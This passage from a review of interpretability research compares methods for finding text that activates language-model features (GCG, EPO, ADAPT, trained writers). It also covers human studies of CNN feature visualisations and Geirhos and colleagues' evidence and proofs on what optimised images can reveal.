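Some of the prompts also corrected existing interpretations. The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO and its extensions produced prompts that reached higher activations and named famous people from the past. Another feature, whose published description was misleading, responded mostly to the number "1".

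### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to avoid two weaknesses they had seen in GCG, its dependence on the starting text and its tendency to get stuck. ADAPT has three main parts:

1. **Beam search.** The search starts from many single tokens and extends them with tokens that the model itself considers likely. At each step, it keeps only the prompts with the highest activations. It also inserts tokens in the middle, because a search that could only add to the end might keep repeating one activating word.
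2. **Mixed replacements.** Each later iteration chooses at random between replacements with high gradient estimates and replacements that the model considers likely in that position.
3. **Separate groups.** Three groups of prompts develop independently, and each always keeps its best ones. This prevents variants of a single prompt from taking over.

ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but its weight starts low and grows during the search.

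The main test used 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Cardoso and colleagues selected features that varied in how often they were active, how many different tokens activated them and whether they responded to single tokens or longer passages. The test compared methods only on the highest activation, ignoring fluency, and included BEAST, a gradient-free beam search. Each cell shows how often the method in the row beat the method in the column.

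| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. They often failed on different features, which helps explain why a combination of the two works well throughout the model.

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features here, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. The limit on cross-entropy explains only part of the reversal. Just 124 of GCG's 306 outputs in ContextBench met it, but EPO also had the higher average across all outputs. Another likely reason is that Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on six independent prompts and took the best result, while ContextBench ran it on one prompt at a time. Six independent attempts are more likely to avoid a poor local maximum than EPO's prompts, which tend to become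 variants of one another.

ADAPT can also search for text that activates two features together. To keep the feature that is easier to activate from dominating, as can happen with images, it follows Shabalin and colleagues and maximises (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10, where a and b are the two activations. This formula gives 8 for activations of 8 and 0, but 4,096 for 4 and 4. For one feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

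### A noisy estimate and an unreliable search

To test how well the gradient predicts useful replacements, Cardoso and colleagues reused prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 features. They tried 64 new replacements from the 1,024 with the highest gradient estimates and another 64 to which the model assigned high probability.

Within the first set, tokens with higher estimates were hardly more likely to improve the activation, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Many tokens in the second set that improved the activation had poor estimates, and those with the worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient is therefore useful for finding occasional large gains, but a search that relies on it alone will miss many good replacements.

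The starting text also matters. In 62% of comparisons on 50 mostly difficult features, GCG reached a higher activation from a prompt written by a language model than from random tokens. This test used only one prompt of each kind, the best and worst starting points from the main experiment, so it probably exaggerates the benefit of starting with natural text. Activations also varied between runs from the same prompt, with a median difference of 20% of the strongest dataset example's activation.

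Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find prompts that move a model's activations away from an unwanted trait, such as excessive agreement with the user. Starting from a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts than starting from random tokens, and they were nearly as effective. But the most effective prompts were often fragmented or mixed several languages.

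### Whether a fluency penalty helps

Cardoso and colleagues found that using a fluency penalty with GCG neither steered the search away from poor local maxima nor made the results easier to interpret.

For the first test, the researchers ran GCG with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Larger penalties led to lower activations. For the second, three raters, including one of the researchers, scored prompts that GCG without the penalty, GCG with λ = 1, and ADAPT produced for 60 features. Scores ranged from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's ratings, while ADAPT's ratings were significantly higher.

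Activation was a better predictor of interpretability. For GCG without a penalty, a prompt's activation relative to the strongest dataset example had a correlation of 0.645 with its interpretability rating. The great majority of prompts with higher activation than that example were interpretable, even though the search did not favour fluent text.

The correlation may be somewhat inflated because the researchers added ten features with high activations to a set of 50 mostly difficult ones. The raters also saw the dataset examples and an explanation of each feature, so they only had to recognise a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one from a garbled prompt.

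These results are evidence against adding a constant penalty to GCG, but not against fluency in general. ADAPT takes its starting prompts and many of its replacements from the model's predictions, which favours natural text from the beginning. This may have contributed to its high ratings, although the experiment did not test its effect separately from the rest of ADAPT's design. The penalty also serves a different purpose in ContextBench. Someone who wants to know which ordinary messages would activate a feature needs fluent text, even if garbled text shows the pattern equally well.

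### Training a model to write the text

A learned prior can produce fluent text without a penalty, much as an image generator produces natural-looking images. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction in the original model's activations. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and real text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for text that made the original model's activations point in the requested direction.

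The researchers compared methods on 64 target activations taken from real text. They measured similarity as the cosine between the target and the closest activation that the new text produced, after subtracting the average activation from both.

| Method | Similarity | GPU-seconds per target |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.39 | 274.5 |
| EPO | 0.40 | 932.0 |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 0.56 | 6.3 |
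| Trained writer, best of 8 texts | 0.81 | 3.4 for 64 texts |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG and EPO. Each started only once from random tokens, and both optimised the similarity without subtracting the average. The times also exclude the time needed to train the writer, which works for only one model. A researcher studying a few features may still spend less time running a separate search for each.

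The trained writer's texts were slightly more probable than the original passages according to another language model, so strong activation does not require garbled text. With eight attempts per feature, the writer activated 89% of 512 SAE features, and for 31% it exceeded the strongest activation in the 10 million tokens.

The generated texts were less useful than dataset examples for explaining the features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from one or the other, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. Descriptions based on the generated texts identified only 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71% for dataset examples. The generated texts were less varied, so the descriptions were too narrow. Choosing a more varied set from the texts already generated did not close the gap.

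## What people can predict from the images

Researchers have tested optimised images by asking people to study some images for a unit, then predict how the unit will respond to photographs. The last tests of generated text were similar. They judged each description of a feature by how well a language model could use it to predict new activations.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiments on a network's intermediate layers. Each trial concerned one channel of GoogLeNet:

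1. The screen shows nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible.
2. Between them are two new photographs, one that activates the channel strongly and one that hardly activates it.
3. The participant chooses the photograph that they think activates the channel more, then learns the correct answer.

The references were either photographs or images optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also included trials with fewer references.

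| Experiment | References | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One strong | 64% | 73% |

Accuracy was close to chance without references, so the optimised images helped, but photographs helped more in every arrangement. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. The score for optimised images fell by ten points between the two experiments, so the size of the photographs' advantage is less certain than its direction.

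The result does not seem to be due to viewers' inexperience or a poor choice of channels. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels picked for their clear images gave only slightly higher accuracy than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

Photographs have an advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. If a channel responds to dogs' noses, the references and the correct answer may all show dogs, and a participant can match them without noticing the noses. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network responds to natural images. They add that optimised images were supposed to be more precise because they need not look natural. Matching photographs is a legitimate way to make a prediction, but a correct match does not show that the participant knows what caused the response.

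### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit's activation. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit. One copy had a plain 90 × 90 pixel square placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other had the square where it reduced the activation least. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more.

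This tests the main argument for optimisation, which is that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds to birds, its optimised image should show a bird without a branch. A participant who has seen that image, and is then shown a photograph of a bird on a branch, should choose the copy in which the square covers the branch.

The experiment recruited 323 people online and analysed 50 for each of five conditions. Accuracy was 60% with no references and about 67% with nine optimised images. It was 66% to 67% with each of the other three kinds of reference:

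- nine photographs
- five photographs and four optimised images
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the unit

People did significantly better with references of any kind than with none, but the differences between kinds were not significant. Simple rules that ignore the unit would have done nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied area.

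The task may be too insensitive to distinguish good references from better ones. The blurred photographs showed directly which patch was important, yet they gave no improvement. Two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. The result is therefore evidence against a large advantage for optimised images, but a small one could have gone undetected.

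Accuracy also varied widely between units. One unit in a late layer seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, which was easy to recognise in the references and the test photographs. For another unit, accuracy was clearly below chance. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

### Larger networks and harder photographs

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-photograph task to ask whether larger or newer networks are easier to interpret. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

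Neither a network's size nor its training data made its units easier to interpret. With photographs as references, people were around 80% accurate for every network, and they scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than on GoogLeNet. They did worse with optimised images than with photographs throughout, and their scores with optimised images tended to fall as the networks' own accuracy rose.

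That decline may partly reflect the optimisation method. Researchers had developed it mostly on GoogLeNet, so its settings may suit that network best. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network but kept the rest of the method the same. They made no optimised images for the ViTs because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

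Changing the test photographs affected accuracy much more than changing the network. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ImageNet images do, but accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

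A small example shows how someone can know a unit's best image and still predict badly. One unit computes x1 + x2, and another computes twice the smaller of x1 and x2. Among images of length 1, both have the same best image, (0.707, 0.707), and the same highest activation, 1.414. But they rank other images differently:

| Image | x1 + x2 | Twice the smaller pixel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
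| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first unit responds more strongly to the image with one bright pixel, and the second to the image with two grey pixels. Both units have the same optimised image, so it cannot show this difference.

### VITAL's user studies

Newer methods may produce more helpful images than the 2017 recipe. The *VITAL* paper reports two studies of its images, which are made to produce activations like those of real photographs. In the first, 58 volunteers rated how well images of classes matched the class names, and how well images of inner units matched photographs that activate those units. The volunteers also described some images without knowing the class. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The median similarity score between descriptions and class names was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion.

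The ratings for inner units are biased towards VITAL, because participants compared its images with the same kind of photograph that VITAL uses to make them. The descriptions are better evidence, but they mainly test whether people recognise the class, not whether the image shows what the network uses.

The second study gave 42 people the task with the covered photographs, using four class units and nine inner units of ResNet-50.

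| Method | Class units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier coordinates | 90.5% | 87.3% |

Even the Fourier images, which are close to the 2017 recipe, scored far above the 67% of the 2021 study. These trials were probably much easier, so the two sets of results are not comparable. The differences between methods are also small. MACO's 92.9% would match 39 correct answers out of 42, three short of a perfect score.

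The paper reports no results with photographs as references or with no references. It therefore compares optimisation methods only with one another, and does not show whether any of them is more useful than dataset examples.

### A shortcut, and two tasks that avoid it

Participants can do better than chance in the two-photograph task without learning what activates the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the networks from 2023, using photographs as references. They then replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a ViT (46 participants), instead of the expected 50%.

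The weakly activating references make this possible. If they all show corn, for example, a participant can reject the test photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. The shortcut can also reverse a ranking. ResNet-50 scored 83% in 2023 and the ViT scored 80%, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline, while the ViT is about 26 points above its own.

The control without references in the 2020 experiments could not reveal the shortcut, because it also removed the weak references. But the trials with a single strong reference avoid the shortcut, and photographs still led by nine points in those trials.

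Colin and colleagues then used two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. For each feature, participants saw an image made with Fel and colleagues' MACO, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people and SAE features from six vision transformers.

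In the table, a pointing score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
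| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were worst at predicting where DINOv2's features were active and agreed least on how to describe them, but they were most confident about these features. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well people predict or agree. This is a reason to give less weight to studies that only ask people how clear an image looks.

Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher on both tasks. The correlation with the pointing score was 0.91, though it is based on only six models. Colin and colleagues suggest that people know what to look at when the area is compact, but have to guess what its parts have in common when it is diffuse.

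The study cannot show how much the optimised images contributed, because every participant saw them together with the photographs and heatmaps. Leaving the MACO image out of half of the trials would have made it possible to measure its effect.

### The case for using both

Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that these tasks do not resemble its intended use. Olah and colleagues checked their optimised images against dataset examples and used the images to suggest hypotheses rather than to predict activations from a quick look. The 2021 study tested part of this reply by showing people a mixture of photographs and optimised images. They were no more accurate than with either alone, although any improvement would have been hard to detect in that task.

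The reply is stronger for units whose dataset examples are hard to interpret. For one Stable Diffusion feature, the examples shared a diagonal composition that was easy to miss, but the optimised images showed it clearly. Such cases may be uncommon, in which case they would barely affect an average over randomly chosen units. An experiment that selected units with ambiguous dataset examples would be a fairer test of what optimisation adds.

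Participants also had little opportunity to investigate, because they learned the task in a few practice trials and saw a fixed set of images. A researcher, by contrast, can repeat the optimisation with other settings, compare related units and edit photographs to test a guess. The experts in the 2020 study knew more than the other participants but had the same tools, so their similar scores do not show that expertise is useless in research.

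The tasks also don't cover how units work together, because each trial concerns one unit or feature. Most of the studies used ordinary channels, some of which are probably polysemantic. Someone could correctly predict a channel's strongest responses and still not know how later layers use those responses.

None of this is evidence that optimised images lead to better hypotheses. The studies did not test this directly, which would involve showing one group photographs and another group both photographs and optimised images, having each group propose hypotheses, and checking those hypotheses on edited photographs.

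### Showing optimised images to people in a brain scanner

Images can also be optimised for a model of the viewer's own brain. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did this in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly by measuring changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

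The model combines Inception V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, with a regression fitted to scans of people watching two hours of film clips. It reduces each frame's activations from 21 layers to about 78,000 numbers, f(x). For each voxel, the regression finds weights β so that β · f(x) predicts that voxel's response. Because β · f(x) has the same form as the objective for a direction in a layer, activation maximisation can use it directly.

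Shinkle and Lescroart optimised images for five regions of the visual cortex. They first standardised each region's weights and subtracted the average over the five, so that each image would emphasise what distinguishes its region from the others. After 2,500 optimisation steps in Fourier coordinates, the images for a face-selective region contained recognisable parts of faces, and those for V3, an earlier visual area, contained high-contrast patterns.

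People then viewed the images in the scanner. For both people in the first test, four of the five regions responded most strongly to the images made for them. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. In a second test, four people viewed images based on four other people's average predictions. Four of the five regions again responded most strongly to the images made for them, and the difference was significant in three.

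This is a demanding test of the model, which had learned only from responses to films. Optimisation often finds inputs that exploit a network's quirks, and there would be no reason to expect patterns that mattered only to Inception V3 to activate the intended brain regions. The results show that the model can often predict which images a region will respond to most, even when the images look nothing like the films. The test compared only images made for different regions, so it does not show whether optimised images activate a region more than good photographs would.

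The study does not show whether viewers understand the images. Participants kept their eyes on a central dot and paid attention to the pictures, but they did not have to explain or predict anything. A face-selective region can respond to a face-like pattern even if the person does not know what the region responds to. The researchers interpreted the images themselves, and they already knew what most of these regions respond to. Testing understanding would require people without that knowledge to study the images for a region and then predict which new photographs activate it.

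## Whether the images reflect how natural inputs are processed

People can use optimised images to predict some of a unit's responses, but this does not show that the network processes those images as it processes photographs. The output unit for "cat" might reach a high activation because earlier units detected ears and paws, or because of a combination of activations that no photograph causes. An image that relied on such a combination would reveal little about how the network recognises cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann, Bilodeau and colleagues investigate this problem in *Don't trust your eyes* with an experiment on a trained network and a proof about how much a maximum can reveal.

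### Comparing activations layer by layer

The experiment uses GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1, and the optimisation method from *Feature Visualization*. It examines units in the last layer because each represents a known class, so there is no doubt about which photographs should activate it. The check works as follows:

1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten optimised images for each.
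2. Run these images through the network, along with photographs that it classifies correctly.
3. At each layer, compute the Spearman correlation between the activations caused by two images. This compares the order of the activations, from weakest to strongest, and ignores their exact values.
4. Average the correlations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (s_same), two photographs of different classes (s_diff), and an optimised image with a photograph of its class (s_vis).
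5. Rescale the result: score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means that the optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that the optimised images resemble those photographs only as much as photographs of other classes do. If the correlation in a layer were 0.40 between photographs of the same class, 0.30 between photographs of different classes, and 0.31 between optimised images and photographs of their class, the score would be 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues used a sample of pairs because a full comparison of ImageNet's validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years.

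The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for optimised cat images as to those for photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The score rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from a photograph in its edges and colours. But they argue that a good optimised image of a cat should activate the same units as a photograph of a cat in the middle and later layers, which are supposed to detect object parts and more complex concepts. They conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

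The low scores might mean only that the optimised images were unlike the network's training data. To test this, the researchers recomputed the two photograph baselines with ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which has photographs of things outside those classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled one another much more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore cannot explain the result, although the optimised images may be far more unusual than anything in NINCO.

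### What a low score means

A low score does not necessarily mean that an image activates the class unit through different units than natural images do. The correlation includes every activation in the layer, whether or not it contributes to the class unit. For example, photographs of aeroplanes also activate units for sky and runways. The main argument for optimisation is that it can isolate what the aeroplane unit responds to, but an image that did this would leave out the sky and runways and so score lower. Weighting each activation by its relevance to the class unit, as VITAL does, would make the comparison fairer.

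The correlation also depends on where each pattern appears. If a channel with four positions has activations of 3, 0, 0, 0 for a photograph and 0, 0, 0, 3 for an optimised image, the Spearman correlation is −0.33, even though both images contain one copy of the same pattern.

These objections weaken the conclusion but do not overturn it. Photographs of the same class, which set the top of the scale, also differ in background and layout. However, they often have one main object near the centre, whereas optimised patterns tend to repeat across the image. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

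The evidence is also limited to ten output units of one network and one optimisation method. Many published visualisations show hidden channels, and nobody knows in advance which photographs to compare these with. One could use each channel's dataset examples, but a polysemantic channel would then need a separate comparison for each of its meanings.

### Results for later methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the check on it. *Feature Accentuation*, the 2024 method that starts from a photograph and penalises changes in another layer's activations, did well on it. The experiment optimised 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, each towards its own class for 100 steps. It then used the Pearson correlation to compare each result with other photographs of the same class.

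Ordinary visualisations did badly again. The accentuated photographs resembled photographs of their class more than those photographs resembled one another, so the accentuated ones would score above 1 on Geirhos and colleagues' scale.

Starting from a photograph gives the method a large advantage, because an image that hardly changed would score about 1. A score above 1 is more impressive, since it suggests that the optimisation strengthened features that the class's photographs share. Without the penalty, the images' scores fell towards the low scores of ordinary visualisations. A very strong penalty kept the early layers close to natural but lowered the scores in later layers, so a moderate penalty worked best.

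*Feature Accentuation* also reports that as random weights replaced the trained ones in more and more layers, the optimised images first changed towards seemingly random targets and eventually stopped changing. This shows that the images depend on what the network has learned, unlike the results of some attribution methods. But being processed like natural inputs did not make the images much more useful to people. In a two-choice prediction test, accuracy was 58.4% with accentuated images, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation.

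The main evaluations of two newer methods, VITAL (2025) and EnergyDPS (2026), do not include this check. The closest result is *VITAL*'s two-dimensional map of penultimate-layer activations for five dog breeds. Photographs formed five clusters, and VITAL's images fell near the centres of the right ones. Images from Fourier-based methods all landed on a single point far from the photographs. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, but it was hard to see a dog in them, so an image can produce natural activations without being understandable to people.

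The map is weaker evidence than the full check because it shows only one late layer, and even ordinary visualisations score better in late layers. VITAL would probably do well in the layers whose activations it matches to those of photographs, so a fair test would have to use other layers. VITAL might also do worse than expected because it ignores positions, which the check takes into account.

It is harder to predict whether a network processes EnergyDPS images the way it processes natural ones. The method's sampling should keep the images closer to photographs, but the quality scores and ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected do not measure which units in earlier layers the images activate.

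MACO's evaluation included a related measure, the distance between generated images and class photographs in the network's intermediate layers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that presents the same evaluation, calls this the plausibility score. The score has no baseline from photographs of other classes, so MACO's smaller distances do not show whether its images would score near 0 or near 1 on the check. The thesis warns that none of its measures is sufficient alone.

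*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) also suggests that natural and optimised images can produce similar representations in different ways. The method starts from a white canvas and makes sparse changes until an image encoder gives the image a representation similar to that of a target. The results do not look like the target to people. When such an image was gradually blended into a photograph of the target, the similarity often fell sharply before recovering. If the optimised image were just a faint version of the photograph, one would expect the similarity to stay high. However, blending can itself create unnatural images, so the obvious comparison is a blend of two photographs of the same target.

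### What the extremes leave open

Even an optimisation method that always found the true maximum could leave most of a unit's behaviour unknown. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for a viewer who knows only the inputs at which a function f is lowest and highest, and its values there, f_min and f_max. The viewer may use any rule to predict f at other inputs from this information.

Predicting the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every input is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This is true even if the viewer knows that the function is monotonic, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling.

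For example, consider two functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

| x | x^20 | 1 − (1 − x)^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions keep rising from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so a perfect visualisation of their lowest and highest points would be the same for both. But at x = 0.5, one function is close to 0 and the other is close to 1. If a viewer predicts the value g there for both, the errors are about g and 1 − g. These add up to 1, so at least one error must be about 0.5 or more.

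Two neural networks can easily give the same outputs at some inputs and different outputs at others. For example, ReLU(2x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) are both 0 at x = 0 and both 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1. Training does not rule out either function, because each is the best fit to some set of training data.

The proofs cover several kinds of function. In the table, "no" means that no rule can guarantee a good prediction, although a prediction may still happen to be right.

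| What the viewer knows about the function | Exact value? | Approximate value? | Nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No | No |
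| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the proof rules out only guarantees better than a quarter of the range, instead of half. A limit on how fast the function changes can also make it easier to predict. If a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its slope can never exceed 1, it must be a straight line, so the viewer can predict it everywhere. With a limit of 2, it could be either of the ReLU functions above. Adversarially trained networks tend to have outputs that change more slowly with the input, so their visualisations may be more reliable, but the theorem does not guarantee this at the rates of change found in practice.

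The constraint on the image also matters. Suppose a unit has two pixels as inputs, each between 0 and 1. The affine functions x1 and 1 − x2 both have a minimum of 0 at the image (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), so finding these two images doesn't determine which function the unit computes. The functions still differ at (1, 1), where the first is 1 and the second is 0.

If the image's length were fixed at 1 instead, their optimised images would differ. For 2x1 − x2, the two-pixel unit without its ReLU, the best image is (0.894, −0.447) and the activation is 2.236. Multiplying them gives the unit's exact weights, (2, −1). Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make affine functions predictable in this way. Units deep in a network are not affine, so this does not show that visualisation is reliable in general, but the theorem assumes a simpler optimisation than most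 researchers use.

### How much a worst case matters

The theorem concerns guarantees and does not show how often visualisations mislead people about real units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. But they leave open how likely training is to produce them, because that would require a much better understanding of what networks learn from realistic data.

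People can predict responses from optimised images better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem. Trained units may often behave as viewers expect, and the test photographs were chosen to produce very high or very low activations. The theorem implies only that a viewer cannot tell from the optimised image alone whether a particular unit behaves as expected.

The theorem isn't a reason to prefer dataset examples either. They would pass the experimental check because they are natural images, but two functions can have the same ten highest-scoring photographs and still behave differently on other photographs, even very similar ones. Geirhos and colleagues say their proofs extend to this case. Any finite set of observations has this problem unless the viewer assumes something about the cases in between.

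The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units, using an earlier study's measurements of how well people predicted each unit's responses. They started the optimisation from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. People had tended to do better on units whose gradient direction changed less at the start (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001).

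This support is only preliminary. The correlation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps, and a different measure, based on how far the optimisation strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless see simpler, more structured networks as one way forward. The other is to abandon activation maximisation.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. Their conference slides for *Don't trust your eyes* describe exploration as generating hypotheses. For example, a researcher who sees wheels in a unit's optimised image hypothesises that the unit detects wheels, then looks for evidence elsewhere. A researcher who uses the image for confirmation already believes this and treats the wheels in the image as proof.

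The functions x^20 and 1 − (1 − x)^20 both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a unit's responses at these extremes cannot confirm which one it computes. A single measurement at x = 0.5 can, because the first function is close to 0 there and the second is close to 1. For an image unit, the equivalent is to measure its response to photographs that activate it moderately, or to photographs with the suspected feature removed.

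Choosing among several optimised images makes confirmation even less reliable. When Bladon and Bent optimised images for a face-selective brain region from several starting points, the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activity. They recommend inspecting all the images and choosing a representative one by eye. This is reasonable for illustrating a hypothesis, but a researcher who expects a face and picks the most face-like image makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Bladon and Bent also warn against inferring what a region encodes from such extreme images.

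Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining optimised images with other evidence, including dataset examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does this for directions that represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". It uses the method from *Feature Visualization* and finds that the optimised images are consistent with the patterns in the dataset examples. It also finds that two ways of choosing the direction for a concept give largely similar images. This similarity gives some reassurance that both directions represent the general concept, but it limits the images' use for deciding which direction represents it better.

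Someone who controls a network can change what its visualisations show with little effect on its accuracy, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on the visualisations. Showing dataset examples alongside them does not fully solve this problem, because the examples can be manipulated too.

Even without manipulation, an image can pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its optimised image shows a realistic cow in a field. The network would process that image much like the training photographs, and the unit's dataset examples would also show cows in fields. Testing the unit on photographs of empty fields, or of cows on a beach, would reveal that it responds to grass rather than cows.
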